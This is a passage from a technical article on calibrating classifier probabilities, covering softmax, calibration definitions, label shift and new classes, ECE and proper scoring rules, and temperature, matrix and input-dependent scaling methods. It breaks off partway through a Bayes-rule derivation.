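# Calibrated uncertainty from classifier outputs when class proportions shift and new classes appear

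## Classifier scores, calibration and kinds of shift

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers also give each class a number, which people read as a probability, such as 88% for cat and 12% for dog. This reading is justified only if the classifier is calibrated, which means roughly that about 88% of the inputs given 88% for cat really are cats. Raw outputs are often poorly calibrated. In post-hoc calibration, a developer tries to correct them by using held-out labelled data to fit a map from the outputs to better probabilities, without changing the classifier.

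Further problems arise when a classifier is used on data unlike the data its developers had. The class proportions may change, the inputs may look different, and some inputs may belong to none of the listed classes. A cat-or-dog classifier given a photograph of a rabbit still returns two percentages that add up to 100. Whether such percentages are calibrated is a separate question from whether they can express the chance that neither label is right, though the two are easily confused.

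### From logits to probabilities

For an input x, a classifier with K known classes computes one raw score zₖ for each class k. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

sₖ(x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all K classes makes the results add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. The class with the largest logit is the predicted class, and its softmax probability is the classifier's confidence.

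A classifier trained on equal numbers of cat and dog photographs might give one photograph logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog. Since exp(2) is about 7.389 and exp(0) is 1, the probability for cat is 7.389 / 8.389 = 0.881, which leaves 0.119 for dog. The predicted class is cat, with confidence 0.881.

Nothing in this arithmetic ties 0.881 to a frequency. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so doubling every logit the classifier produces changes no labels but raises the confidence for this photograph from 0.881 to 0.982. Halving every logit lowers it to 0.731. All three versions are equally accurate, but at most one of these confidences can match how often photographs like this one show a cat. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes how a classifier can shift all its probability onto the top class, keep its accuracy, and become arbitrarily badly calibrated.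 A classifier can also be underconfident. An online review of calibration by the institute appliedAI describes one that is always correct but whose confidence is always barely above 1/K. Even perfect calibration doesn't make a classifier useful, since one that answered 50/50 to every cat or dog photograph would be perfectly calibrated on balanced data but couldn't tell cats from dogs.

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise log loss rather than to maximise accuracy directly. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Its expected value is smallest exactly when the outputs equal the true probabilities of the classes given the input, so a classifier that reached this minimum would be perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible.

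Real networks don't reach it. They learn from finite data, and a network that already classifies almost every training example correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explained in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the test photographs got worse, which means its probabilities deteriorated even as its accuracy improved. Guo and colleagues also found that calibration error grew with depth and width, and with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim to have established causes.

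It is unclear how far this well-known finding generalises. Guo and colleagues contrasted their networks with those of 2005, which were well calibrated on two-class tasks. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, reports a later finding by Minderer and colleagues that a model's structure affects calibration more than its size does, and that recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. Lane also cites work by Bai and colleagues in which logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters. Calibration therefore has to be measured for each model, because neither size nor age reliably predicts it.

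### Three definitions of calibration

Meteorologists studied calibration long before machine learning existed. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions rather than of single predictions, and when each input has K probabilities, the inputs can be grouped in different ways. Below, s(X) is the vector of K probabilities for input X, and Y is the true class.

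- Confidence calibration groups inputs by their confidence. Among all inputs with confidence c, the predicted class is right in a share c of cases: P(Y = predicted class | confidence = c) = c, for every c.
- Classwise calibration groups inputs by the probability of one class at a time: P(Y = k | sₖ(X) = a) = a, for every class k and every value a.
- Full calibration groups only inputs with the same entire vector: P(Y = k | s(X) = v) = vₖ, for every vector v and every class k.

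Full calibration is also called canonical, strong, joint or multiclass calibration. Lane gives "top-label calibration" as another name for confidence calibration, but *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) uses it for a stricter condition, so it is worth checking which is meant.

Gupta and Ramdas also give the smallest example in which confidence calibration holds but full calibration fails. In a cat-and-dog version, a second, worse classifier outputs 0.6 for cat on half of the photographs, group A, but only 20% of them show cats. On the other half, group B, it outputs 0.6 for dog, and all of them show dogs. Confidence calibration holds because every prediction has confidence 0.6 and the classifier is right on 60% of the photographs overall. Full calibration fails because 0.6 is wrong within each group. For example, only 20% of the photographs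 with the vector (0.6, 0.4) show cats. In the original version, the classes are diseases. A patient who hears "disease D, probability 0.6" wants to know what fraction of the people who heard the same thing have D. Confidence calibration instead pools that patient with everyone who heard 0.6 for any disease.

When there are only two classes, classwise and full calibration coincide, since the probability for dog is one minus the probability for cat. Confidence calibration remains weaker, as groups A and B show. Silva Filho and colleagues, and Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, are therefore wrong to state that all the definitions coincide in this case.

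With three classes, a classifier can be classwise calibrated without being fully calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a classifier that outputs the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 equally often and is calibrated both in confidence and classwise. But the first class never occurs when the output is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and it occurs 20% of the time when the output is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Classwise calibration requires only that the first class occur 10% of the time on average over these two outputs.

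The same thing happens, less neatly, in real networks. Gupta and Ramdas examined a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Among test photographs with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence was 0.545 and accuracy nearly matched it, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) examined another CIFAR-10 network after recalibrating it with a single adjustable parameter. At a significance level of 0.01, a statistical test did not reject confidence calibration (p = 0.017) but did reject classwise calibration (p < 0.0001). The probabilities for two of the ten classes were systematically off, in opposite directions.

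Researchers settle for the weaker definitions mostly because full calibration is so hard to check. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that distinguishing a fully calibrated predictor from one that is far from fully calibrated requires a number of samples exponential in the number of classes, and Gupta and Ramdas regard the task as infeasible once there are four or five classes. But the weaker definitions ignore information that can matter a great deal. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a car whose camera reports "no creature" with probability 0.9. The car should arguably behave differently depending on whether the remaining 0.1 belongs to "person" or to "animal", but a check on confidence alone cannot distinguish the two outputs.

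Full calibration concerns the frequency of each class given the classifier's output, not given the input, so two photographs with identical outputs can have very different true probabilities of showing a cat. Calibration is also relative to a population of inputs, which the P in each definition refers to. If the original cat-or-dog classifier is calibrated, then in the population that the calibration set represents, 88.1% of the photographs with output 0.881 show cats. In a different population, the same output may not match the proportion of cats.

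### Label shift, input shift and new classes

The source data are the data on which developers fitted the classifier and its calibration map, and the target data are those on which the classifier is used. Here p denotes the true probabilities in the source data and q those in the target data. Because p and q can differ in any way, useful results require an assumption about what stays fixed.

Under label shift, the class proportions change, q(y) ≠ p(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, q(x | y) = p(x | y). Suppose an animal shelter that houses nine dogs for every cat adopts the cat-or-dog classifier. Its cats look like the cats in the training photographs, but they make up a smaller share of the animals. A photograph with logits (2, 0) is therefore less likely to show a cat than it was in training, because a larger share of the photographs with those logits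 now show dogs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which the symptoms of the illness are unchanged but a patient with a cough is more likely to have it. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) gives the case of a diagnostic model that moves to a hospital where the same diseases have different prevalences. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) lists "prior probability shift" and "target shift" among the other names for label shift.

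*A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* (2020) defines input shift, or covariate shift, as a change in the distribution of inputs, q(x) ≠ p(x), that leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged, q(y | x) = p(y | x). Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier was trained mostly on daylight photographs, and users now send mostly night-time ones. The mix of photographs has changed, but the true probability that any particular photograph shows a cat has not. The classifier's estimate of that probability may be much worse for night-time photographs, because it had few of them to learn from.

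The target inputs alone don't generally show which assumption applies. The shelter's nine dogs per cat change the distribution of photographs too, so a shift in q(x) is compatible with either assumption. Choosing between them takes background knowledge, and a common rule of thumb is based on causes. Label shift suits problems in which the label produces the input, as diseases produce symptoms and objects produce images, while input shift suits problems in which the input produces the label. The rule is rough, because photographs count as a label-shift problem under it, but a move from day to night changes what photographs of cats look like, and then q(x | cat) = p(x | cat) is false.

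A new class is one that has probability zero in the source data and more than zero in the target data. Rabbits arriving at the shelter are a new class for the cat-or-dog classifier. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, use the arrival of COVID-19 in a diagnostic system whose developers had never seen a case. Write ε for the new-class share, the fraction of target data that belongs to new classes of any sort. The target inputs are then a mixture:

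q(x) = (1 − ε) · q(x | known) + ε · q(x | new)

New classes can appear together with either of the other changes. Garg and colleagues study their combination with label shift, where a new class appears and the known classes may change in proportion but not in appearance. When there is no new class (ε = 0), this reduces to ordinary label shift. For new classes in general, labelled source data carry no direct information about q(x | new), and Garg and colleagues argue that any method amounts to guesswork without assumptions about how the new class relates to the old ones.

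### What a correct open-set answer contains

The new-class probability u(x) is the probability that an input x belongs to a new class. By Bayes' rule, u(x) = ε · q(x | new) / q(x). The share ε is one number for the whole target population, while u(x) varies from input to input and averages to ε over that population. If a tenth of the shelter's photographs show rabbits, u(x) may be near 0 for a sharp picture of a cat, near 1 for a sharp picture of a rabbit, and somewhere in between for a pair of ears behind a sofa.

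An input can only belong to known class k if it belongs to some known class in the first place. The chain rule of probability therefore gives

q(k | x) = (1 − u(x)) · q(k | x, known)

for each known class k, with u(x) left over for "none of these". The K + 1 numbers add up to one. Return to the photograph with logits (2, 0), and grant for the moment that 0.881 is the correct target probability of cat supposing that the animal is a cat or a dog. If u(x) is 0.3, the full answer is 0.617 for cat, 0.083 for dog and 0.3 for neither. If u(x) is 0.9, it is 0.088, 0.012 and 0.9. Cat remains about 7.4 times as probable as dog throughout, but in the second case "cat" is a poor bet.

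Developers can also use this formula as a design. PULSE, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, computes this product as its final step. It trains one model to estimate the probability that an input comes from the known classes, which corresponds to 1 − u(x). It then adjusts the original classifier's probabilities for the new proportions of the known classes and multiplies them by that estimate.

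The factor q(k | x, known) expresses uncertainty about which known class is right, assuming one of them is. The factor 1 − u(x) is the probability that this assumption holds. Uncertainty about the assumption and uncertainty among the known classes can vary independently, and open-set label uncertainty includes both. A blurred photograph from a household that owns one cat and one dog may warrant a 50/50 split between the two, with u(x) practically zero. A clear photograph of a rabbit has u(x) near 1, however the remaining probability is divided between cat and dog. The K outputs of an ordinary softmax always add up to one, so even perfect outputs give only the conditional probabilities q(k | x, known). The appliedAI review describes using a classifier's confidence to label an image "unknown" when the confidence falls below a threshold. That rule treats an even split between cat and dog as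 if u(x) were high.

### Measures of calibration and detection

The most widely used calibration measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort n labelled predictions by confidence into M bins, usually of equal width. For bin m, let nₘ be the number of predictions in it, acc(m) the fraction of them that are correct and conf(m) their average confidence. Then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

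Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a case with nine images of cats, dogs and toads and five bins of width 0.2. Only the largest probability for each image enters the calculation. The two lowest bins are empty, and the other three look like this:

| Bin | Confidences | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.51, 0.58 | 1 of 2 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
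| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 3 of 4 | 0.750 | 0.6875 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 | 2 of 3 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the nine images gives (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.200) / 9 = 0.104. The classifier is underconfident in the middle bin and overconfident in the other two, and taking absolute values stops these errors from cancelling. Perfect agreement in every bin would give an ECE of 0. Kull and colleagues define a classwise version, which makes the same comparison for each class's probability and averages the results over the classes. ECE has well-known defects, including its dependence on the choice of bins, but papers still report it more or less by default.

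The Brier score and log loss avoid bins by scoring each prediction against its label. Let yₖ be 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class:

Brier score = Σₖ (sₖ − yₖ)²

log loss = −Σₖ yₖ · log sₖ

Both are averages over the test data, and lower is better. For the photograph with probabilities 0.881 and 0.119, the Brier score is 0.028 if the animal is a cat and 1.552 if it is a dog. Log loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.127 for a cat and 2.127 for a dog. The Brier score in this form ranges from 0 to 2, though some authors define it as half this value. Log loss has no upper limit, and a single example whose true class received probability zero makes it infinite.

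Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that only the true probabilities minimise the expected score. They measure more than calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues split the expected score into a calibration loss, the distance between each output vector and the actual class frequencies among inputs with that vector, and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same vector to inputs of different classes. In their ten-example illustration, a Brier score of 0.71 divides into 0.19 of calibration loss, which an ideal calibration map would remove, and 0.52 of refinement loss, which would remain.

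Detecting new classes requires different measures. Suppose a detector gives each input a score that is meant to be higher for known classes than for new ones, and accepts the input as known if the score reaches a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of known-class inputs it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of new-class inputs it accepts. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies.

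AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known-class input scores higher than a randomly chosen new-class input, with ties counting one half. Suppose three animals from the known classes, cats and dogs, score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two rabbits, a new class, score 0.7 and 0.5. The known animal scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Scores that carry no information give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would not change it.

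The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is the share of new-class inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs. It corresponds to a single point on the ROC curve, and lower is better. If the detector accepts 30 of 100 new-class inputs, the rate is 30%. Some authors treat new-class inputs as the positives instead. If the scores are reversed to match, AUROC stays the same, but the false positive rate at 95% generally changes, so these rates are not comparable between papers with different conventions.

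## Fitting a calibration map after training

To calibrate a trained classifier, a developer sets aside labelled examples not used in training, runs the classifier on them, and keeps the logits and the true labels. The developer then chooses a family of maps from logits to probabilities and picks the one with the lowest average log loss on the held-out examples. Every later input goes through the unchanged classifier and then through this fixed map.

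Calibration sets are usually small because developers prefer to use labelled data for training. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 photographs, calibrated on 5,000 and tested on 10,000.

Fitting the map uses the same loss as training, but a map with one parameter is much less likely to overfit than a large network, which is the usual explanation for why the fit improves calibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, think this explanation is incomplete, because in theoretical work on logistic regression, calibration does not simply get worse as parameters are added.

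### One temperature for every input

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying the softmax. Write rₖ for the recalibrated probability of class k:

rₖ(x) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature of 2 halves every logit, which for the logits (2, 0) lowers the probability for cat from 0.881 to 0.731, as before, and leaves the predicted class unchanged. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and one below 1 raises the confidence. As T grows, every class approaches probability 1/K, and as T approaches 0 the top class takes everything. (ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, uses much larger temperatures, but to separate inputs rather than to match frequencies.)

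Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 photographs, each with logits (2, 0) or (0, 2), and the classifier is right about 731 of them. The average log loss is 0.665 at T = 1 and reaches its minimum, 0.582, at T = 2, where the confidence equals the share of correct predictions. In a real calibration set the logits vary, so a single temperature is a compromise across them.

Finding T is easy. Mattei and Loureiro show that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum, and Guo and colleagues needed only about ten steps of a standard optimiser. However, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that the code Guo and colleagues had published sometimes failed to converge and made log loss worse on average. The code's maintainers have since fixed it.

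The method also works without access to the logits, since the logarithms of the output probabilities give the same result. It fails when the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set. Every reduction in T then lowers the log loss, so the fit drives T towards 0 and every confidence towards 1. This is correct if the classifier is infallible, but more likely the calibration set was too small to contain an error. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, or regularising the fit slightly.

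### Maps with more freedom

A single temperature can't correct a classifier that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs. Other maps can, but they have more parameters to fit. In the table, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, and s is the classifier's original probability for one class.

| Map | Output | Numbers to fit | With 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | softmax of zₖ / T | 1 | 1 |
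| Temperature scaling with class biases | softmax of zₖ / T + bₖ | K + 1 | 101 |
| Vector scaling | softmax of wₖzₖ + bₖ | 2K | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | softmax of Wz + b | K² + K | 10,100 |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | 2 per class | 200 |
| Beta calibration | σ(a log s − b log(1 − s) + c) | 3 per class | 300 |
| Histogram binning | share of the class among calibration examples in the same bin | 1 per bin and class | 1,500 with 15 bins |
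| Isotonic regression | best non-decreasing step function of s | 1 per step and class | depends on the data |

The last four maps are for two classes, where one fit is enough. With more classes, developers usually fit one map per class, treating all the others as "not this class", and then rescale the results to add up to one.

Platt scaling is the oldest of the parametric methods here. In the cat-or-dog example, z is the difference between the two logits, which is 2. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, σ(az + b) is 0.731, the same as with temperature 2. With b = −1.2 instead, it is σ(−0.2) = 0.450, and the prediction changes to dog. Fitting a and b doesn't require much data. When Platt scaling fails, the usual reason is that the logistic curve has the wrong shape, and Berta and colleagues show how easily this happens. If the inputs of two classes follow bell curves of different widths, the right correction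 for a logistic regression classifier includes the square of the logit, which neither Platt scaling nor temperature scaling contains.

Beta calibration adds a third number, which allows it to adjust high and low probabilities differently. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, it lowers a cat probability of 0.881 to 0.600, but one of 0.119 only to 0.110. When a = b, it reduces to Platt scaling. Fitting three numbers also takes little data, but the curve still has a fixed shape that may not suit the classifier. Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 must be clipped because the formula takes their logarithms.

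Temperature scaling with class biases, also called bias-corrected temperature scaling, keeps one temperature and adds a constant to each class's logit. When these parameters minimize log loss on the calibration set, the average predicted probability for each class equals that class's share of the set. A temperature alone doesn't guarantee this match, which is why the biases matter for estimating class proportions. The method needs calibration examples from every class, and the bias for a rare class may be estimated from very few.

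Vector scaling also gives each class its own scale. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty estimation, notes that this lets it correct miscalibration that differs between classes. It has the same weakness with rare classes, and must now estimate two numbers per class from the same few examples. Matrix scaling lets every old logit affect every new one. It could learn, for instance, that a high score for cat means less when the score for fox is also high. To learn this reliably, it needs enough photographs for which both scores are high, and the same holds for every other pair of classes.

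Histogram binning and isotonic regression assume no formula for the curve. If the classifier gives 40 calibration photographs a cat probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and 29 of them show cats, histogram binning outputs 29/40 = 0.725 for every later photograph in that bin, with a standard error of about 0.07. Narrower bins make finer distinctions but contain fewer examples, so their outputs are noisier. Whatever the bin width, two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary can get very different probabilities, even if they are close together.

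Isotonic regression finds the boundaries from the data, requiring only that the output never fall as s rises. Suppose five photographs with cat probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 show a dog, a cat, a dog, a cat and a cat. With cats labelled 1 and dogs 0, the second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and outputs 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The outputs of 0 and 1 are based on only three photographs. If the next photograph with probability 0.2 shows a cat, the log loss is infinite. For this reason, isotonic regression had the worst log loss of the methods that Berta and colleagues compared on tabular data, although its Brier score was competitive with temperature scaling's.

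### Which maps preserve the predicted class

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear map with this property. If a map Wz + b keeps the largest logit in the same position for every possible z, then W must multiply all the logits by the same positive number, though it may also add the same amount to each, and the entries of b must all be equal. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so only the temperature affects the probabilities. Any vector, matrix or bias map that does more than this will change the prediction for some logits, though perhaps not for any that occur in practice.

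Binning can change predictions as well. With two classes, isotonic regression never reverses the order of two photographs, but it can move a photograph's probability from above 0.5 to below it. With more classes, the separate fits can give a different class the highest probability. Guo and colleagues found that binning methods tended to lower accuracy in this way. A change of prediction isn't always harmful, since a classifier that predicts cats too often might become more accurate when a bias term corrects it. Mattei and Loureiro still recommend temperature scaling over matrix scaling for classifiers that are already very accurate, because more of their predictions are correct and could be made wrong.

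A map that is flexible and leaves predictions unchanged must be nonlinear. One example is a multiclass form of isotonic regression, which preserves the order of the class probabilities by applying the same increasing function to all of them. It fits this function to pooled data from all classes instead of fitting each class separately.

### Why flexible maps overfit

Matrix scaling on CIFAR-100 fits 10,100 parameters on 5,000 photographs in the usual split, or about 50 per class. For most pairs of classes, the classifier is uncertain between the two on few or none of these photographs. Matrix scaling still fits a weight for every pair, using whatever values lower the log loss on those 5,000 photographs. Much of the pattern these weights capture is due to chance and won't recur in new photographs, but the weights will still change the probabilities there.

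Unregularized matrix scaling can make a classifier's probabilities much worse. Berta and colleagues fitted several maps to the outputs of five networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling lowered the test log loss by between 0.13 and 0.96, while unregularized matrix scaling raised it by between 8 and 38. They didn't try to fit the matrix map on ImageNet, where the 1,000 classes would have given it just over a million parameters.

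They also ran 1,365 experiments on tabular data, using seven kinds of model on 65 datasets with three test splits each. Unrestrained matrix scaling made the log loss worse on almost half of the datasets. To fix this, they apply temperature scaling first and then fit a matrix map with penalties for departing from it. The penalties are stronger for larger groups of parameters and weaker when the calibration set is larger, so with little data the result stays close to plain temperature scaling. This version lowered log loss by 0.021 on average, compared with 0.015 for their best temperature scaling, while the unrestrained matrix raised it by 0.064.

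Flexible maps do poorly when there is too little data to fit them, but their flexibility can help, depending on the classifier. On CIFAR-100, the penalised matrix improved the log loss of LeNet-5, a small early network, by 0.273, about twice as much as temperature scaling did. For a 110-layer network, the matrix improved it by 0.608 and temperature scaling by 0.602, a difference that hardly justifies giving up temperature scaling's guarantee of leaving the predicted classes unchanged.

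### Guo and colleagues' comparison of 2017

Temperature scaling became popular because of a comparison by Guo and colleagues. They knew of no earlier use of it for calibration, though Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a test for two-class forecasts that Cox published in 1958. Guo and colleagues trained or fine-tuned networks on six image datasets and several datasets of news articles and film reviews. They fitted each map on held-out data and measured ECE with 15 bins on a separate test set. Some of their results follow, with ECE in per cent.

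| Data and network | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 1.74 | 4.29 |
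| Reuters news, small text network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.15 |

In the networks Guo and colleagues tested, ECE was typically between 4% and 10% before calibration. A single temperature removed most of it, and vector scaling, which can fit a different scale for each class, produced nearly the same scale for all of them. They concluded that miscalibration in these networks was "intrinsically low dimensional".

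Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in ten of the 15 combinations of image data and network, so they overstated their results when they wrote that it beat every other method on the image tasks. Histogram binning did better on Stanford Cars, for example, and vector scaling did better for two of the five CIFAR-100 networks. On the Reuters articles, the classifier was already well calibrated, and temperature scaling made its calibration slightly worse. ECE also measures only confidence calibration, so it can miss classwise errors like those that Kull and colleagues found after a one-parameter correction.

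### Newer and pretrained networks before calibration

The networks of 2017 were mostly overconfident, but many newer ones are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet and found that the three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were systematically underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% versus 3.8%). This conflicts with the finding by Minderer and colleagues that accuracy and calibration were improving together.

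The newer networks were easier to correct, however. Temperature scaling, fitted on a tenth of ImageNet's validation photographs, reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% but the Vision Transformer's only to 2.1%. An underconfident network needs a temperature T below 1, so requiring T to be at least 1 as a safeguard would have left ConvNeXt uncorrected. Hekler and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of the underconfidence. Pretraining on a larger image collection is one possible cause, but their Vision Transformer had that as well.

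The pattern did not carry over to pretrained networks fine-tuned on four sets of medical images, where the convolutional networks, old and new, were better calibrated than the transformers. On ImageNet, the multiclass isotonic method and a method based on smooth curves beat temperature scaling, but on the medical images temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable. A shortage of calibration data might explain the change for the breast ultrasound images, which numbered only 780 in total, but it is a less convincing explanation for the retinal scans, which numbered more than 109,000.

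In the largest recent comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared 420 models on eight image tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms. They found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, with every calibration method they tried. They also found that training losses meant to improve calibration were unnecessary if the developer fitted a map afterwards.

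These results don't contradict those of Hekler and colleagues, who compared designs with one another rather than with the same designs trained from scratch. But they make it unsafe to assume that a pretrained classifier is overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Mattei and Loureiro cite work by Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) in which language models were fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but both fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning damaged their calibration.

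### Temperatures that vary by input

A single temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, including those that are right and were already too cautious. A developer who could choose a temperature for each calibration example after seeing its label would minimise log loss by setting it near 0 when the prediction was right and usually very high when it was wrong. Labels are not available in use, so a map that varies the temperature between examples must rely on signs in the input that a mistake is likely.

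The simplest source for an input-specific temperature is the logits. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) uses a small neural network to compute a temperature from them. The predicted class never changes, because all the logits for a given input are divided by the same number. The method assumes that the pattern of logits is informative about errors, and it gives two photographs with identical logits the same temperature.

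Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, use the features from which the classifier computes its logits. They train a variational autoencoder to compress these features so that each class forms its own cluster. For a new input, the autoencoder measures how typical the input is of each of the K classes, and a small network turns those K values into a temperature. The method assumes that misclassified inputs lie far from the cluster centres, as they tended to on CIFAR-10. When Joy and colleagues moved gradually from the average features of a car to those of a bird, the temperature rose in between. From cat to dog it stayed high throughout, which is desirable if the classifier often confuses the two.

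The gains were uneven. For one network on CIFAR-100, ECE was 5.76% without calibration, 3.76% with a single temperature and 2.95% with varying temperatures. For another network on CIFAR-10, the improvement from 1.41% to 1.13% was smaller than the variation between training runs. Joy and colleagues also tested how well confidence identifies predictions to reject. A single temperature made confidence slightly worse for this purpose, but varying temperatures did not. This can happen because, with three or more classes, a single temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence.

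Density-aware calibration, which Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, introduced, reads the distance between an input and the training data. At each of several layers of the network, the method finds the distance dₗ from the input's features to those of its k-th nearest training example, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The temperature is a weighted sum of these distances:

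T(x) = w₀ + Σₗ wₗdₗ

The layer weights cannot be negative, so a greater distance never raises the confidence. With one layer, w₀ = 0.5 and w₁ = 3, a photograph with logits (2, 0) at distance 0.5 gets temperature 2 and a cat probability of 0.731. Another with the same logits at distance 1.5 gets temperature 5 and a cat probability of 0.599. Tomani and colleagues fit the weights on the ordinary calibration set by minimising the squared error. The rescaled logits can then go through any other calibration map. The method assumes that a classifier is less reliable where it saw few training examples, and that distance between features is a fair measure of this. It also requires access to the hidden layers and to stored features from the training data.

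Energy-based calibration uses a quantity that the softmax discards. The energy of an input is −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is about −2.13 for the logits (2, 0) and −12.13 for (12, 10). Both sets of logits give the same probabilities, but the second has a much lower energy, which often indicates a more familiar input. In *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024), Kim and Kwon start from the ordinary fitted temperature and raise or lower it for each input according to its energy. Learning the size of the adjustment requires outlier data as well as the usual calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues, for instance, used pictures of textures unrelated to the classification task. The method therefore depends on energy separating reliable predictions from unreliable ones, and on the outliers being a useful guide to the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later.

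### The assumption behind the fit

All ordinary post-hoc calibration assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the calibration data and the data in use come from the same distribution. In the example with 1,000 photographs, T = 2 was right because 73.1% of the predictions were correct. If only 60% are correct in use, the fixed map still outputs 0.731. Maps that use distance or energy can respond to an unfamiliar input, and their inventors had shifted data in mind. But the size of the response is still fitted to the calibration set and any outliers used with it, so it is not guaranteed to be right on other data.

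All these maps also divide all the probability among the K known classes. If the photograph at distance 1.5 shows a rabbit, the output is still 0.599 for cat and 0.401 for dog, and even an infinite temperature would only change it to 0.5 for each. Fitting a separate map for each class doesn't solve this. The maps' outputs can add up to less than one before rescaling, but every calibration example belonged to a known class, so the shortfall reflects errors and inconsistencies among the separate fits rather than the new-class probability u(x). Rescaling then removes the shortfall.

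## When the proportions of known classes change

A calibration map fitted on source data gives wrong probabilities once the class proportions change. Under label shift, a developer who knows the old and new proportions can correct these probabilities with Bayes' rule, without retraining the classifier or labelling target data. The new proportions are usually unknown, so most of the research is about estimating them from unlabelled inputs.

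### The Bayes correction

Let p(k) be the share of class k in the source data and q(k) its share in the target data. Bayes' rule for the target data is

q(k | x) = q(x | k) · q(k) / q(x)

Under label shift, q(x | k) equals p(x | k), and Bayes' rule for the source data gives p(x | k) = p(k | x) · p(x) / p(k). Substituting this into the first formula,

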